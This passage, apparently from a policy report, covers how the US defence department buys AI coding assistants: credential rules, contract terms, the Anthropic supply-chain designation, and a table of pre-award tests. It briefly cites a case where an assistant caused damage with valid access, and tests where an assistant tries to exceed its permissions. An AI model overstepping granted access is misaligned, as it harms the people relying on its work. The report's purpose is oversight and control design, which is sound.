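The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) is the Department of Defense's (DoD's) scheme for verifying that contractors meet its security requirements. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, even contractors at Level 1, the lowest, need a current status in a DoD database and must affirm their compliance every year. Under DoD's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (July 2026), contracting officers must work to "remove or revise"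 the CMMC requirement in at least some cases. An office should therefore check the current rule before relying on a certificate as evidence.

SP 800-171 partly covers the credentials an assistant uses. Contractors must identify programs that act on behalf of users, apply least privilege, keep audit logs and be able to trace actions to individual users. But it sets no maximum lifetime for a token and doesn't clearly require a separate account for each assistant. A contractor could run an assistant under a developer's login and argue that the log traces every action to that developer, as the rules require.

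The duties also depend on what information the system holds. The contractor's three mapping libraries are public. If none of its other repositories holds controlled information, the contractor could give the updater the original 90-day token for all 40 without breaching 252.204-7012, even though the libraries would end up in a mission-planning system at IL5. The planning system's own code is different because it counts as controlled technical information.

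A procurement office should base its terms on both where the software will run and how sensitive the source code is. It should also define incidents to include damage an assistant causes with valid access. Otherwise, a contractor might be unsure whether it has to report a case like PocketOS, where no attacker was involved.

### Contract terms in the September instruction

DoW Instruction 8430.01 binds DoD components, so a vendor or contractor has to meet only the requirements included in its contract. Four parts of the instruction are directly relevant to that contract.

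**Training on government data (3.6.d).** The rule requires vendors to guarantee that government data will not be used to train outside models, but DoD may still train its own model on that data. It covers services that DoD components use to develop the department's proprietary software, so a contractor could argue that its own subscription isn't covered. The office should put the same ban in contracts for finished software and require contractors to impose it on their vendors and subcontractors.

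**Access to contractors' data (3.3.d).** Contracts will give the government access to metrics on business value, delivery speed and team performance, "and supporting data", from contractors' and subcontractors' systems. A contractor could reasonably say that a log of token use supports none of these metrics, so the contract should list the nine log fields by name. Those fields identify individual developers, and the Department of War requires components to handle such data under privacy law. The parties should agree in advance who may read it.

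**Cloud services (3.7.b).** A hosted assistant must have a FedRAMP authorisation that suits the impact level of the data, and an authorising official must issue and maintain an ATO. Licence terms must address audit rights and records management. Components must follow DoD guidance that prohibits unapproved click-through agreements. Without that ban, a developer installing an assistant could click "accept" on data terms that no contracting officer had read.

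The instruction is weaker on incidents and exit. Cloud contracts "should" include incident reporting, continuous monitoring, exports in non-proprietary formats, and help with leaving the service, including the return and destruction of data. An office can omit these terms and still comply, but it should treat them as mandatory for an assistant that can push code or use secrets.

**Buying routes (3.8).** DoD prefers its software acquisition pathway, a process for delivering software quickly and in stages. By default, programmes on this pathway use either a commercial solutions opening, in which the office publishes a problem and companies propose products to solve it, or an "other transaction", which is an agreement outside most of the usual procurement regulations. Components must consider existing department-wide agreements before they buy commercial software.

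GAO, Congress's auditor, also found agencies using agreements outside the procurement regulations to develop more advanced AI. These faster routes need more careful drafting because standard clauses such as 252.204-7012 don't automatically apply to an other transaction, so the office has to write in any duties it wants. The cancelled February call allowed prototype awards either under the FAR or outside it, so two winners could have started with quite different obligations.

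*Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a DoD memo of 20 October with templates for buying language models. The templates carry out White House principles on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality", with standard wording for both solicitations and contracts. A similar DoD template for assistants' credentials would save each office from writing its own. According to the memo's attachment, suppliers closer to the model's developer generally have more information about the model. This applies to coding assistants too, since a company that builds a code editor around someone else's model may not learn of a model change much before its customers do.

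### The Anthropic designation

A purchase can also fail because the supplier becomes unavailable. Anthropic held a $200 million DoD contract and was the first company to deploy a leading AI model on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. It refused to let DoD use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, while DoD insisted on being able to use it for any lawful purpose.

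On 27 February 2026 President Trump and Pete Hegseth, who leads DoD, announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. On 3 March Hegseth formally found, under a procurement law called FASCSA, that Claude posed a significant supply chain risk. DoD's chief information officer then ordered all Anthropic products removed from the department's systems within 180 days. Contractors could no longer use them in DoD work either.

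Hegseth also designated Anthropic under a second law, and the company challenged the two designations in separate courts. Newsmax's *Court Won't Block Pentagon Blacklist of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal judge in California blocked the second designation on 26 March, while an appeals court in Washington declined on 8 April to suspend the FASCSA designation. The California court set the second designation aside on 27 August. On 25 September the Washington court upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one.

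That designation remains in force. On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 18 November, the government urged the full court to refuse, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). For now, a contractor that uses Claude in DoD work risks breaching its contract. The ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the federal government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

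The government argues that Anthropic's restrictions could disable military systems during an operation, and that it acted because of the contract terms, not the company's opinions. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that Emil Michael, DoD's technology chief, said on 20 November that Anthropic's terms also rule out weapons development and battlefield management. He argued that companies in the defence supply chain can't rely on a tool that refuses such work. But Anthropic says in its petition that it agreed to drop every restriction except the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare.

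Anthropic argues that Congress aimed the law at hostile foreign actors, that DoD skipped the required notice, and that the designation punished the company for its views on AI safety. In her dissent, Judge Karen Henderson wrote that the law doesn't cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The California judge found that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

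The Washington majority held that a supplier's motive doesn't matter. The law covers the risk that someone may "manipulate" a product's design or operation, and the judges counted training a model to refuse certain tasks as manipulation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter its government model after deployment. The court still gave weight to Anthropic's training of the model and its theoretical ability to push updates.

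This reading could also apply to other vendors, because they release updates and train models to refuse some requests. Whichever side eventually wins, a procurement office can reduce the uncertainty by listing the intended uses in the solicitation, having each bidder confirm in writing that its terms allow them, and testing the assistant on sample tasks for each use before award. It can also require a government employee to accept each new model version before it is used for government work.

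### What it takes to replace an assistant

Suppose the contractor's package updater runs on Claude and has to change models within 180 days. The work would go roughly as follows:

1. Find every use of the old model. Products from other companies may rely on it, as the Cursor editor did at PocketOS. The record of models that accompanies a release helps, but it won't reveal an assistant that a developer uses only to read code.
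2. Copy the records. Anthropic normally keeps commercial customers' data for 30 days, so a team that waited until day 180 could recover at most the last 30 days of sessions from the company.
3. Test the new assistant and update the approval file. The authorising official decides whether the change needs a new authorisation.
4. Revoke the old access. This includes the model vendor's key, any app the vendor installed on the code platform, secrets stored for the pipeline, and trust rules that let the old service sign in.
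5. Remove old rules files, saved memory and permission files, some of which may contain passwords.

The updater uses a GitHub App that belongs to its own organisation, so the account, branch rules and register entry can stay in place when the model changes, provided the log records the model version. If the team had installed the vendor's app, it would have to replace that identity in every rule that names it, and records from before and after the change would be harder to connect. This is a good reason to require that the assistant's account belongs to the department or the contractor.

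An office buying an assistant on the scale of 100,000 users should also require one central control that suspends every copy. If an administrator needed two minutes to remove each user's credentials by hand, the job would take more than 3,300 hours.

DoD now has other suppliers. In May it signed agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, to deploy AI on its classified networks. But a programme needs more than a second contract to be ready to switch, because products differ in their settings, log formats and tools. The programme could test a second assistant on its sample tasks and have it approved, but withhold working credentials until the assistant is needed. This takes some staff time and a second set of reviews, so it makes most sense when important work depends on the assistant.

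### A Senate bill and a Canadian tender

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand have proposed reporting duties for companies with DoD AI deals worth at least $100 million. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that these companies would have to disclose who can access their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They would have to report national security incidents within 72 hours of discovery, and worrying model behaviour within seven days of determining that it is material. They would also have to certify at least every 90 days that their information was still accurate.

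The bill was still a proposal on 8 October, and it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Its deadlines would also be slow for reporting a leaked token. GitHub keeps records of copied and pushed code for seven days, so a report made on the seventh day could arrive after the evidence is gone. Procurement offices can set a shorter deadline by contract now, including for companies below the bill's threshold.

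Other governments are also trying to buy these tools. CanadaBuys' *Artificial intelligence-enabled software development applied to information technologies* shows that Canada cancelled a tender from December 2025 and reissued it with a closing date of 28 July 2026. Earlier bidders could ask for a debriefing or feedback session. The US cancellation notice did not mention feedback. Such feedback might have helped companies prepare for the next call. For security, allied buyers can all start from the joint guidance on agents that their cyber security agencies published in May.

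### Requirements for a solicitation

Bidders can describe almost any control convincingly on paper, so the office should watch the important ones work. The demonstration stage in the February call would have been a good time to do this. Each bidder could connect its assistant to two test repositories containing fake secrets, and a government tester could run the checks in about a day. A contractor that sells finished software could demonstrate the same controls on its own systems without showing other customers' code.

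Long lists of requirements can discourage small companies. The office can limit this by matching the terms to the assistant's access. If a contractor's assistant only drafts code in a sandbox and has no credentials except the model vendor's key, the terms on repository tokens are unnecessary. An assistant that can push code should meet all the terms, whatever the size of the company.

In the table, "required" marks an existing rule, "advised" marks a "should" in the instruction, and "proposal" marks a term that goes beyond both.

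| Requirement | Evidence to demand | Test before award | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate identity, owned by the buyer or contractor | A sample log with the assistant and the person in separate fields | Two people start the same task, and the log distinguishes both people and the assistant | Proposal; SP 800-171 already requires contractors to identify programs acting for users in covered systems |
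| Narrow scope | A list of every permission and the reason for it | The assistant tries to change the second repository, merge its own work and read a fake secret, and fails each time | Least privilege required in covered systems; the specific limits are a proposal |
| Short-lived credentials | Token settings, and a list of any keys that don't expire | The tester copies a token and tries it after one hour, and the platform refuses it | Proposal |
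| Exportable logs | A full export with the nine fields, and the retention period for each record | The tester performs 20 known actions and finds all 20 in the export, using another company's software | Auditing required for approved AI services; open formats advised for cloud services; the nine fields are a proposal |
| Notice of model changes | A promise of 30 days' notice, or immediate notice for urgent security fixes | The bidder switches versions, and the pipeline stops until a government employee accepts the new one | Record of models and versions required; notice and acceptance are a proposal |
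| Incident deadlines | A named contact, a reporting plan and past reports | The office announces a mock token leak on a Friday evening and times the response | 72 hours required under 252.204-7012; incident reporting advised for cloud services; 24 hours for a leaked credential is a proposal |
| Shutdown | Instructions that a government employee can follow without the vendor | The employee stops the assistant in the middle of a task, and a token it already holds stops working within five minutes | Proposal |
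| Exit | A plan for returning records, destroying data and revoking every key | The bidder closes a test account, returns its records in an open format, and the old keys fail | Advised for cloud services; the revocation test is a proposal |
| No training on government data | The contract term, and a list of every company that receives prompts | None can prove it, so the office checks the settings and secures a right to audit | Required for approved AI services; extending it to contractors' own tools is a proposal |
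| Cloud authorisation | The authorisation documents, including the list of covered features | The office confirms that they cover the coding agent as well as the vendor's chat service | Required for cloud services |
| Permitted uses | Written confirmation that the vendor's terms allow each intended use | The assistant completes a sample task of each kind | Proposal |
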